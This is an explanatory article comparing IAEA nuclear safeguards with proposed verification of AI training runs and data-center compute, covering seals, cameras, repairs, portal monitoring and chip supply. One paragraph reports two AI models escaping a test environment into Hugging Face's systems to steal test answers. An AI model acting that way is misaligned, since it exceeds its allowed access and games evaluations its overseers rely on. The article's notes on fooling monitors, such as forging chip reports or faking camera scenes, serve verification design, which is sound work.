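# Monitoring Nuclear Material and Monitoring AI Compute: Where the Comparison Breaks Down

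## What does nuclear monitoring check, and why compare AI compute with it?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its safeguards combine declarations by states, measurements, monitoring devices and inspections. In unattended monitoring, cameras, seals and radiation detectors gather evidence in a plant while no inspector is there. Researchers and AI companies have proposed a comparable system for compute, which means the computing work that goes into AI models or the capacity to do it. Inspectors and instruments would check data centers, which house thousands of AI chips, for breaches of an international agreement on AI. No such agreement exists yet, and doubt about whether anyone could verify one is a major reason to study the nuclear precedent.

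### What the IAEA verifies

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and obliges every other party to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), these agreements cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities and explicitly provide for seals and cameras. In practice, the materials that matter are uranium and plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that both are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation.

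The process starts with a declaration, in which the state lists its nuclear facilities (mines, mills and some waste sites are exempt), provides their floor plans, and reports how much material each one holds. Even a false declaration is useful, because a state that wants to cheat has to lie in detail, which makes the lies easier to catch.

Material accountancy turns the declaration into a sum that inspectors can test. For any area of a plant over any period:

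opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

For items that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the gap between the recorded amount and the amount found should be zero. For powders and liquids, the gap is rarely exactly zero because every measurement has some error, so inspectors check whether it is larger than that error can explain.

Inspectors then visit and make quick, rough measurements of many containers, to catch the removal of a lot of material from a few of them, and precise measurements of a random sample, to catch the removal of a little from many. Sampling saves a lot of work. If 50 of the 1,000 containers in a store are short, a random sample of 45 will include at least one of them about nine times in ten. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material, and it inspects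 regularly every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It also makes some visits at random times.

The IAEA uses seals and cameras, which it calls containment and surveillance, so that inspectors do not have to measure everything again at each visit. If the seal is intact and the camera recorded no movement, the earlier measurement still holds. Unattended counters and radiation detectors monitor places where people cannot safely stand. When the evidence is inconsistent, the IAEA asks the state to explain, repeats measurements or requests extra access. In principle, it can report a problem to the United Nations if it cannot verify compliance, even without proof that the state diverted material, and governments then decide how to respond. Baker notes that in practice the agency seems to save such reports for serious cases with fairly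 clear evidence.

These checks cover declared facilities, but the system's great failure was to miss undeclared work in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next door to facilities the IAEA was inspecting. The response was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states may accept or decline. A state that accepts it must also report centrifuge manufacturing, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on a nuclear site, among other things. Inspectors can visit those places at 24 hours' notice. With some qualifications, they can also go anywhere else in the country, where they begin by wiping surfaces to collect stray particles of uranium or plutonium. Without the protocol, the IAEA does not certify that a state has no undeclared facilities. Even with it, the agency depends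 heavily on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look.

The track record matches this division. Baker found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity of material (roughly one bomb's worth) from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under such agreements, and the safeguards at declared sites did not reveal them. The Additional Protocol has had no known major failure, but few states have tested it. The whole operation is modest in size. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari count about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Baker puts the 2022 verification budget at about $150 million.

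### One batch of fuel

Suppose a power reactor orders 60 fresh fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods filled with low-enriched uranium. Each assembly has a serial number. The factory reports the shipment and the reactor operator reports the receipt, so the IAEA has two records that should agree. Inspectors count the assemblies in the fresh-fuel store and read their serial numbers.

Most power reactors refuel every year or two, with inspectors present. The operator loads the new fuel assemblies into the core and closes the reactor vessel, and from then on a seal or a camera shows whether anyone has opened it. As the reactor runs, some of the uranium turns into plutonium. Nobody can weigh the plutonium in a running reactor, so the operator calculates the amount from the reactor's power and the time the fuel has spent in the core. An exact figure isn't necessary for the accounts at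 this stage, because all 60 assemblies are still there and still whole.

After a few years the crane moves the spent assemblies to a deep pool of water. They now contain plutonium that could be used in a weapon, and they are too radioactive to approach. Inspectors count the assemblies and check that they give off radiation as spent fuel should. Cameras record the pool between visits. Some years later the operator loads the assemblies into heavy storage casks, which the IAEA seals.

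To steal a fuel assembly, the operator would need a crane and a shielded container to lift it out, and the camera over the pool would record both. A dummy left in its place would need the right serial number and the right radiation. The stolen assembly would then have to go to a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve fuel to extract the plutonium. That plant would either be declared and have its own inspectors, or be secret and risk discovery by other means. None of these checks is especially hard to beat alone, but the operator would have to beat all of them before the next inspection.

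### One training run

AI chips are processors built for the very large numbers of multiplications and additions that AI models require. In a data center, engineers mount several of these chips, often eight, in a server along with memory and ordinary processors. They stack the servers in racks and connect the racks with a fast network. A cluster is a group of chips connected closely enough to work on one problem.

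A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. When training of a new model begins, these numbers are random. Each chip or group of chips takes a different slice of the training text, uses the current weights to predict the next word, compares the prediction with the real word, and calculates how a small change in each weight would have improved the result. The chips exchange these corrections over the network so that they all continue from the same updated weights. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times over weeks or months, with new slices of text each time, and the servers periodically save a copy of the weights in case something breaks. In later stages, the model also generates answers, a program or a person scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

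Training produces a file of weights, which the developer can copy to another building or country like any other file. To use the model, engineers load the weights onto chips and feed in questions, and the chips calculate answers without changing the weights. This process is called inference, and chips used for training can switch to it within an hour.

The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step on two numbers. Capacity is the number of operations per second. For example, a chip with a peak capacity of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second that reaches 40% of it in practice does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second. Ten thousand of these chips do 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> per second, so a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes them about 29 days.

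Nuclear fuel enters a reactor, changes and leaves, and someone can account for it at every step. An inspector used to tracking fuel would find AI compute odd to track, because the hardware stays in the data center while the workload, the particular program and data on the chips, comes and goes.

### Two example rules

A treaty on AI could contain many kinds of rules. Two simple ones are enough to make the comparison definite:

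- **The training rule:** no undeclared training run above a set number of operations.
- **The cluster rule:** no undeclared cluster of chips above a set capacity.

Both leave open what a state may do after its declaration. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that regulatory proposals often cite 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a run and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a cluster. These figures are good illustrations, but nothing below depends on them being the right ones.

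A cluster can comply with the cluster rule and still break the training rule. The cluster rule's threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second corresponds to 100,000 of the chips in the example above. The cluster of 10,000 chips has a tenth of that capacity, so the cluster rule doesn't cover it, yet it can break the training rule in a month. A declared cluster can also host an undeclared training run. Inspectors can check the cluster rule by finding and counting hardware, much as they find and count fuel assemblies, but to check the training rule they must establish what the hardware did.

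### From an "IAEA for AI" to Baker's report

The best-known call for a nuclear-style agency came from three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), they wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build AI far beyond human ability. An international authority would have powers to inspect, audit and restrict any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The founders thought that tracking compute and energy use could go a long way toward making the idea workable, but did not say how to track them.

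Mauricio Baker of Stanford University had taken up that problem a month earlier, in research done mainly as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. Other scholars had already compared the two technologies. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, for example, had drawn lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. But Baker found no earlier work that looked closely at verification. The research covered only one activity, training models on very large numbers of specialized chips, and one approach, mechanisms built into the chips, such as a tamper-evident log of what each chip has done.

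Baker counts an obstacle to monitoring AI compute as manageable if a nuclear verification system faced one at least as bad, and states still adopted the system and it worked. By this test, secrecy is manageable if inspectors have methods that protect it. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and under the later New START treaty the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors count warheads under soft covers that hid the design. Cost is manageable if the rules apply only to compute-intensive work in data centers, since on Baker's rough calculation the inspections themselves would then cost about as much as nuclear ones or less. As for the lack of legal precedent, Baker observes that the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research and experimental reactors, then all declared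 facilities, and were extended to secret ones only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

Baker concludes with "qualified optimism" that, with preparation, most of the foreseeable problems in verifying rules on large-scale training would be ones that nuclear arms control has already overcome. This preparation has two parts. First, someone must develop secure, affordable ways to verify that hardware complies while protecting private information. Second, states must set up an early, incomplete verification system, with legal powers flexible enough to close its gaps quickly when the political will appears.

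The nuclear precedent is decent evidence that states will accept intrusive inspection once a sound method exists, but weak evidence that a sound method can exist for AI hardware. Baker acknowledges in an appendix that nuclear arms control has no obvious analogue to checking what a piece of software or a chip has been doing. For evidence that such checks are possible, Baker relies on a technical proposal by Yonadav Shavit from the same year, in which Shavit called for further research. Baker also expected states to tolerate less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was then a fairly low priority for governments.

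### Why the question is live in 2026

AI security is a higher priority now, at least for the companies. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on AI systems that help to build their own successors. They wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They acknowledged that this would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the inputs are general-purpose, and whoever secretly continues may inherit the lead.

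Their example of a working verification regime was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years. The two countries inspected each other, whereas the IAEA is an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They recommend that any AI treaty rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backstop, and that a new body do this work rather than the IAEA.

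The matter became more urgent in July, when OpenAI disclosed an accident in which two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which they believe the world lacks. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, and they did not suggest basing the tools on nuclear monitoring or any other existing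 system.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The signatories were senior but made up a small minority of staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces a tally based on LinkedIn headcounts, which put them at about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory.

OpenAI has repeatedly referred to the IAEA. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that a body led by the United States, with China as a member, could resemble the agency, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July Altman again named the IAEA as one of three models for an international forum, alongside aviation safety rules and financial standards. In September Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for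 compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. These remarks mostly concern the IAEA as an institution where rivals agree on standards. Such a body could exist without monitoring data centers, but an agreement to slow development would require some evidence of compliance, which makes the details of nuclear safeguards relevant.

Governments have promised little so far. White House officials earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, and Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, objects that Anthropic's essay never mentions China, without which a global pause is not achievable. These are obstacles to signing a treaty. Whether anyone could verify compliance with one depends instead on the properties below.

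| Property | Nuclear safeguards | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Object of control | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips and the workloads on them |
| Unit of account | Kilograms, or counted items | Chips, operations, operations per second |
| Supply | Mines and plants in many countries | A highly concentrated chip industry |
| Threshold | Roughly one bomb's worth of material | Size of a training run or of a cluster |
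| Physical signs | Radiation, stray particles | Electricity use, heat, network traffic |
| Permitted and forbidden use | Fuel or weapon material from the same kinds of plant | Different programs on the same chips |
| Product | Material that is in one place at a time | Weights, which copy like any file |
| Secrets on site | Centrifuge designs and other plant technology | Code, training data, weights, customers' data |

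## Which IAEA monitoring equipment would work in a data center?

Most of the IAEA's unattended equipment would work in a data center after some redesign, but it would show only where the hardware is. A camera or a seal can show that chips stayed in place, but it gives no evidence about their workload, which an operator can change over the network with nobody in the room. The equipment therefore helps directly with the cluster rule but is only a first step toward checking the training rule.

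Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025. In 2023 the agency received data remotely from 165 facilities, about one in eight of the places under safeguards. An older IAEA count listed about 400 radiation detectors and other sensors. In mid-2025 the agency's whole equipment register, including computers and laboratory instruments, listed about 55,600 items that had cost over €259 million, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

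One AI cluster would be a big site by these standards. At the cluster rule's threshold of 100,000 chips, it would have 12,500 servers in about 3,100 racks, assuming eight chips per server and four servers per rack. Sealing every server would take half as many seals as the IAEA verifies worldwide in a year.

### Cameras

The IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes cameras as most effective in storage areas such as spent fuel pools, where few activities could be mistaken for the removal of nuclear material. Two or more cameras typically cover the whole area. The cameras take pictures often enough that any moving item appears in at least two, which shows its direction. If lifting a fuel assembly out of the pool takes at least 20 minutes, one picture every ten minutes, or 144 a day, is enough.

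A data hall is harder to monitor by camera. Technicians walk the aisles every day with carts, tools and boxes of parts, and they could be removing a server on any of these trips. A server on a cart might cross the camera's view in ten seconds, so the camera would need to take a picture every five seconds, or about 17,000 a day. The cameras that the IAEA began to introduce in 2012 are fast enough, since they take up to one picture a second.

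Reviewing the pictures is the harder part. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes the growing volume of surveillance data as already a strain on the IAEA. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorized image review by deep learning, a form of AI trained on examples, at seven facilities in Canada, and it reports that this saves inspectors substantial time. For a data center, someone would have to train such software to distinguish a repair from a removal, which may be difficult because the two look much the same until the part leaves the building.

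### Seals

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container but does not stop them from opening it. Each seal has a unique identity so that nobody can replace it with a copy. Inspectors also have to examine the container and the wire or bolt that holds the seal, which matter just as much. The IAEA treats the check as a yes-or-no test for evidence of tampering.

For decades the usual seal was a metal cap, which inspectors removed and took back to headquarters for examination. Nuclear Engineering International describes its replacement as an aluminum and polycarbonate seal with a unique etched pattern, which inspectors can check on the spot with a special reader. Electronic seals send light around a loop of optical fiber and record the time whenever someone opens the loop. The newest electronic model was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

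An intact seal on a spent fuel cask can be enough to show, for years, that the fuel inside has not been disturbed. Server racks are harder to seal because many have perforated doors to let air through, and all have openings for power and network cables and sometimes for coolant pipes. A seal on the door can show that the door stayed shut, but not whether someone reached in from behind. For seals to be useful, manufacturers would have to supply closed racks with fixed ports, and inspectors would need a quick way to check every surface.

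Even a perfect rack would leave a larger gap, because a seal cannot show what the chips inside were used for. Recent events in Iran help to illustrate how this differs from uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the United States and Israel attacked its nuclear sites. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported in June that Iran had not told the agency how much survived or where it was. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing. If a seal and its container are intact, the uranium inside is still there, however long the inspectors were away. An intact seal on a running rack would also show that the chips are still there, but they could have been used for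 a forbidden training run the whole time.

Seals would work best on chips that nobody is using. Spare parts, retired chips and hardware taken out of service under an agreement could sit in closed containers without power. An intact seal would then show that the chips are still there and have done no work, which is about as much as a seal can show for uranium.

### Enclosures, signed data and remote transmission

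The IAEA also has to protect its own instruments. Its newer cameras keep their sensitive parts in an electronically sealed core that reveals tampering, so other people can replace the outer parts without casting doubt on the pictures. This design could work in a data center almost unchanged.

Enclosing the AI chips themselves would be a much bigger job, because power, data and a great deal of heat have to pass through the enclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a secure processor that oversees an AI chip, possibly inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A false alarm from such an enclosure would destroy a working chip, rather than prompt an investigation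 as it does with an IAEA seal.

Digital signatures show whether anyone has changed a picture since the camera took it. The camera holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to calculate a short code from the picture and the time. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. Encryption stops outsiders from viewing the picture. Together, signatures and encryption let the monitor send evidence through cables that the host controls.

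All of this would work equally well in a data center, but it could also be defeated there in the same way, mainly by faking the scene. Someone could put a photograph of a quiet storage pool in front of a camera, and in 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to counter such tricks. Likewise, a power meter on the wrong cable would produce correctly signed but useless readings. Scher and Thiergart identify a further weakness in proposals for AI chips that sign reports of their own location. The host has physical possession of the chip and could forge the reports if it extracted the chip's private key.

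Backup power is the easiest item to transfer. One of the IAEA's older portable cameras could run on batteries for up to 100 days, and one of its multi-camera systems for about 48 hours. The agency also has a battery-powered lamp, because pictures taken in the dark are inconclusive. Monitoring instruments in a data center would need their own batteries too. Data centers have plenty of backup power, but it belongs to the operator, who could switch off the instruments and leave the chips running.

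Instruments also report on their own condition, so the monitor can tell a month with no activity from a month when the camera was broken. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) lists as a basic requirement that a device work without failure the whole time the inspector is away, for example three months. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA's cameras, electronic seals and unattended detectors worked without failure in more than 99.9% of uses. That is excellent for a pool with a handful of cameras. But if 12,500 server seals failed once in a thousand uses, inspectors would find about a dozen failures at every full check and would have to rule out tampering in each case.

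Remote transmission lets the IAEA collect data without sending inspectors and notice faults sooner. In Ukraine, it has helped the agency keep track of material at facilities its inspectors had difficulty reaching. Remote transmission requires the host's permission. Data centers have fast connections, so the engineering is simple, but operators would be reluctant to let a sealed box send encrypted messages out of a building that holds valuable model weights. A slow link that carries only short messages in an agreed format would be easier to accept. It would suit seals and equipment reports better than video, which inspectors might have to review on site.

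### Repairing a sealed rack

AI hardware needs frequent repair. Suppose, for illustration, that one server in ten needs hands-on work each year. A cluster of 12,500 servers would then need 1,250 repairs a year, or more than three a day. If an inspector had to attend every repair, this one cluster would require 1,250 visits a year, compared with the about 3,000 verifications the IAEA carries out annually worldwide.

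A rack of four servers could have an electronic seal on its door and cameras on the aisles. When a chip fails, its server goes out of service. The simplest rule is to leave the rack shut until the inspector's next monthly visit, an average wait of about 15 days, while the other three servers keep running. Over a year, 1,250 failures that each idle eight chips would add up to 150,000 lost chip-days, or about 0.4% of the cluster's capacity. That seems tolerable, although the inspector would find about a hundred racks waiting at each visit.

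Not every fault can wait, however. A coolant leak may damage the rest of the rack, and a broken network switch can leave many healthy chips idle. Here the operator needs permission to open the rack alone:

1. The operator sends the monitor a notice with the rack number and the reason.
2. A technician opens the door at 9:10, and the seal records the time.
3. The technician takes out the faulty server and puts in a spare from a sealed store.
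4. The faulty server goes into a locked cage in view of a camera.
5. The technician closes the door at 9:34, and the seal records that too.

At the next visit, the inspector compares the notice, the seal's record and the video. The rack should still hold 32 chips, while the store should have eight fewer and the cage eight more. Checking serial numbers would show whether they are the right chips.

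The weak point is the 24 minutes with the door open. The technician could have connected an extra network cable or interfered with an instrument inside the rack, and the camera in the aisle might not show it. The inspector could reopen a random sample of repaired racks to look for such changes. The faulty server must also be accounted for, since it may still contain seven working chips and the operator will want to return it to the manufacturer. Either someone destroys it in front of a camera, or the manufacturer confirms its arrival, much as a fuel factory and a reactor both report the same shipment. Operators may insist on wiping or destroying any storage drives first, because the drives can hold customers' data.

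Because operators must open racks for repairs, a monitor could not apply a seal and leave it for years, as the IAEA does. Seals could still be used, but the monitor would probably need staff on site most days, or would have to trust the operator to open racks and then check them afterward.

### Sealing the building instead of the rack

A larger enclosure avoids most of these interruptions. At some spent fuel stores, the IAEA has started to monitor a whole area with a laser curtain, which detects anyone or anything that enters, instead of sealing each cask. Five facilities in four states had one by the end of 2024. In a busy data hall a laser curtain would go off all day, so the boundary would have to be the outer wall, with checks on what passes through the doors.

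In portal monitoring, inspectors seal or film every exit except a staff door and a freight door, and examine whatever goes through those two. Technicians can then repair and rearrange racks inside freely. Inspectors would first have to confirm that the building has no other exits. The IAEA already checks nuclear plants against their declared designs, and it has the right to do so for as long as a plant is under safeguards.

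American inspectors used portal monitoring at the Soviet missile factory under the 1987 treaty, where they needed to check only vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much smaller, but a cheat would need a lot of them. Removing 10,000 chips in their servers would mean moving 1,250 machines that typically weigh over 100 kg each. Ten employees who each smuggled out two loose chips a day would need more than a year to take that many, and a count of the chips in the hall during that time should reveal the loss. A scanner at the staff door could therefore be adequate even if it missed some chips.

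Portal monitoring is the best fit for the cluster rule when the rule applies to a whole building. It is weaker if the agreement also limits how the chips inside connect to each other, because the operator could rearrange the hall to get around that limit. Scher and Thiergart consider one such limit especially promising. A small group of chips, 128 in their example, would have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough for answering text questions but not for sharing a large training run. Cameras and seals would be useful here because a single undeclared cable could defeat the limit.

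Data centers also change faster than the IAEA is used to. In 2011 the agency planned to replace its cameras between 2012 and 2020, but by mid-2025 it had only "almost completed" the switch to newer models. A data center that upgrades its racks every few years could go through several generations of hardware in that time, and each might need new seals, ports and camera positions.

But frequent upgrades also create opportunities to build in safeguards. For nuclear plants, Whitlock (2024) recommends designing safeguards into a facility rather than adding them afterward, and Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, points out that doing so early reduces the risk of expensive retrofits. A reactor designer gets one such opportunity in several decades. Because data center operators replace their racks much more often, closed racks and built-in places for seals could become common within a few years of a decision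 to require them.

### Equipment that both sides can accept

Both the host and the monitor have to be able to trust every monitoring device. The host needs to know that the device collects and transmits only what the agreement allows, and the monitor needs to know that the host, which has unsupervised access to the device between inspections, hasn't altered it.

The IAEA deals with this partly through joint use, in which the agency and a state or regional authority rely on the same equipment. Some of these authorities supply the cameras or write the software for reviewing the data. Joint use is possible because the camera's sealed core signs each picture. Both parties can check the signature, so neither can change a picture without the other finding out, no matter who provides or repairs the outer parts. Both also receive the same data, so the host knows what the monitor has. The IAEA has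 an independent body check its seals and unattended systems for weaknesses before relying on them.

Under joint use, one side may still suspect that the supplier hid something in the device at the start. Random selection can reduce this suspicion. Suppose the monitor brings ten identical cameras, and the host picks five at random to take apart while the monitor installs the rest. If one camera contains a hidden transmitter, the host has a 50% chance of finding it. If three cameras contain transmitters, the host has a more than 90% chance of finding at least one. The monitor can no longer trust the five cameras that the host took apart, so they can never go into service.

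These methods should be adequate for cameras and seals, which can work without connecting to the computers. They are less convincing for instruments closer to the computation. A device on the network or next to the chip could show much more about the workload, but it could also copy secrets or disrupt the service, and taking apart a few samples may not reveal a flaw in a complex processor. Nuclear monitoring offers less help here because a camera over a fuel pool doesn't need to connect to the reactor's controls.

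Data centers already have cameras, locked racks and inventory software that would be cheap to reuse, but these protect a company from thieves and careless employees, while treaty monitoring has to detect cheating by the company itself or its government. An article in Disarmament Diplomacy criticizes the IAEA for a long tradition of using American domestic security devices, including the metal cap seal, for international safeguards with very minor changes. Staff at the US national laboratories dispute this and say that they did modify the seals. The article's warning applies to data centers whichever account is right. Existing cameras could still be useful as a second source if the monitor also has its own.

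### How soon could monitoring start?

Two studies give very different impressions of how ready such measures are. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. They come from three streams of information: what states report, what the agency collects itself, and other sources such as news and satellite pictures. For each tool Krawec looked for an equivalent in two areas, model development and compute, and judged it by four criteria:

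- **Technical:** how complex would it be to implement?
- **Institutional:** does it need several countries to cooperate, or can one party develop it alone?
- **Political:** who would be interested, willing and able to implement it?
- **Temporal:** could it start within about a year, or would it take many years?

Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail, none of which is a camera or a seal. A public database of news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments gets a high rating because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. It would be modeled on an IAEA system that collects new items twice a day and tags them by country and facility for analysts to check. Voluntary reporting by AI companies, such as how much compute they use, gets a medium rating because companies already publish some information about their models but would have to agree to publish more.

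The itemized list of nuclear material that a plant submits to the IAEA corresponds to a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data center, including chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec calls the idea of such an inventory conceptually sound but gives it a low rating because no central body has the power to demand one.

The ratings are reasonable advice on what to do first, but they are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Of the three, the public database would provide the least information about any particular data center, and the reliability of voluntary reports depends on the companies' honesty. The inventory is the only one inspectors could check by counting, and they could then use cameras and seals to keep it up to date.

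Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors with access to data centers could begin physical monitoring immediately by visiting the sites, counting the chips and setting up security cameras. They expect that chips that report their own location would need better protection against tampering, and that most of the other methods in their study would take years of research. Portal monitoring would probably take somewhat longer than cameras, because the parties would have to choose scanners, test them on chips and agree on rules for searching employees, but it needs no new science.

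The two studies disagree less than it seems, because Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement and ask what is technically possible, while Krawec counts the missing institution as part of the problem. Both are right about hardware inventories, which would be easy to carry out, though nobody can demand them today. "Immediately" is still optimistic for a working system. Cameras could go up within weeks of an agreement, but closed racks, repair procedures and jointly trusted equipment would take longer, and nobody has yet shown that they work together in a large, busy data center.

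## Are AI chips scarce enough to track like fissile material?

Inspectors can seal and film only the chips they know about, so they first have to find out how many AI chips exist and who has them. New chips should be easier to count than new bomb material because so few companies make them. The millions of chips already sold are harder to account for. Critics of the nuclear comparison think it already fails at this step because plutonium is rare and chips are made by the million, but that contrast leaves out how few manufacturers there are.

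### What is rare about bomb material

Uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, and more than a dozen countries mine it. But natural uranium cannot make a bomb, because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually with thousands of centrifuges, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so it has to be extracted from spent reactor fuel at a reprocessing plant.

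The scarce items are highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium and the plants that make them. Only about a dozen countries enrich uranium, and fewer reprocess spent fuel. This is why the IAEA can monitor nuclear material effectively without including uranium mines in its regular accounting.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimates that the world has roughly 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 560 tonnes of separated plutonium. A significant quantity, the IAEA's measure of roughly enough material for one bomb, is 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, so the total is enough for more than 100,000 bombs. Nearly all of it is in nuclear-armed states, and IAEA inspectors have no access to most of it. The agency's good record comes from the small remainder in other countries. An AI agreement could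 not start with countries that hold little, because the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to cover, have a large share of the chips.

### How many chips there are, and who makes them

Analysts usually count AI chips in equivalents of the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A newer chip that does twice as many operations per second counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported in January 2026 that the chips sold so far added up to more than 15 million H100-equivalents and would draw over 10 gigawatts of power. A later count in *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) put the total at 21.3 million by the end of 2025. Emberson reports growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. If that rate has continued, the total at the end of 2026 is around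 70 million.

The number of physical chips is smaller. By October 2025, Nvidia, the largest designer, had shipped about 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Inspectors would therefore have to track on the order of ten million chips, and the number is rising fast.

An H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in a number format common in training, so 100,000 of them reach the cluster rule's example threshold. The world's stock at the end of 2025 was enough for a little over 200 such forbidden clusters. Counted in possible violations, AI compute was much scarcer than bomb material, which was enough for more than 100,000 bombs. A lower threshold would narrow the gap. For the training rule, 10,000 chips could commit a violation in a month, and the world had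 more than 2,000 times that many.

AI chip production is highly concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Most of them depend on one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which in turn depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. No single company has ever had a comparable position in enriched uranium.

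### The argument that AI has no plutonium

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think this concentration is a poor basis for control. Their essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, whose members give some countries access to nuclear material for energy and deny it to others that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Horowitz and Kahn think plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition but no input to AI does.

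They accept that chips come closest to fissile material and that a few firms dominate the supply, but give several reasons why this isn't enough. Large-scale smuggling to China has continued despite tight controls. The dominance of firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong incentive to catch up. Expertise in making slightly less advanced chips is already spreading. Better algorithms also reduce the need for the best chips, and if freely available models are good enough for most purposes, states have less reason to stockpile controlled hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly concludes that people will find a way around any single point of control.

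The claim about Chinese production is the easiest to check, and the evidence so far is mixed. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's is growing faster. These figures suggest that China will not replace Nvidia soon, but a country could break an agreement with far fewer chips than Nvidia makes. Half of those 800,000 chips, each a third as fast as an H100, would be enough for a cluster above the example threshold.

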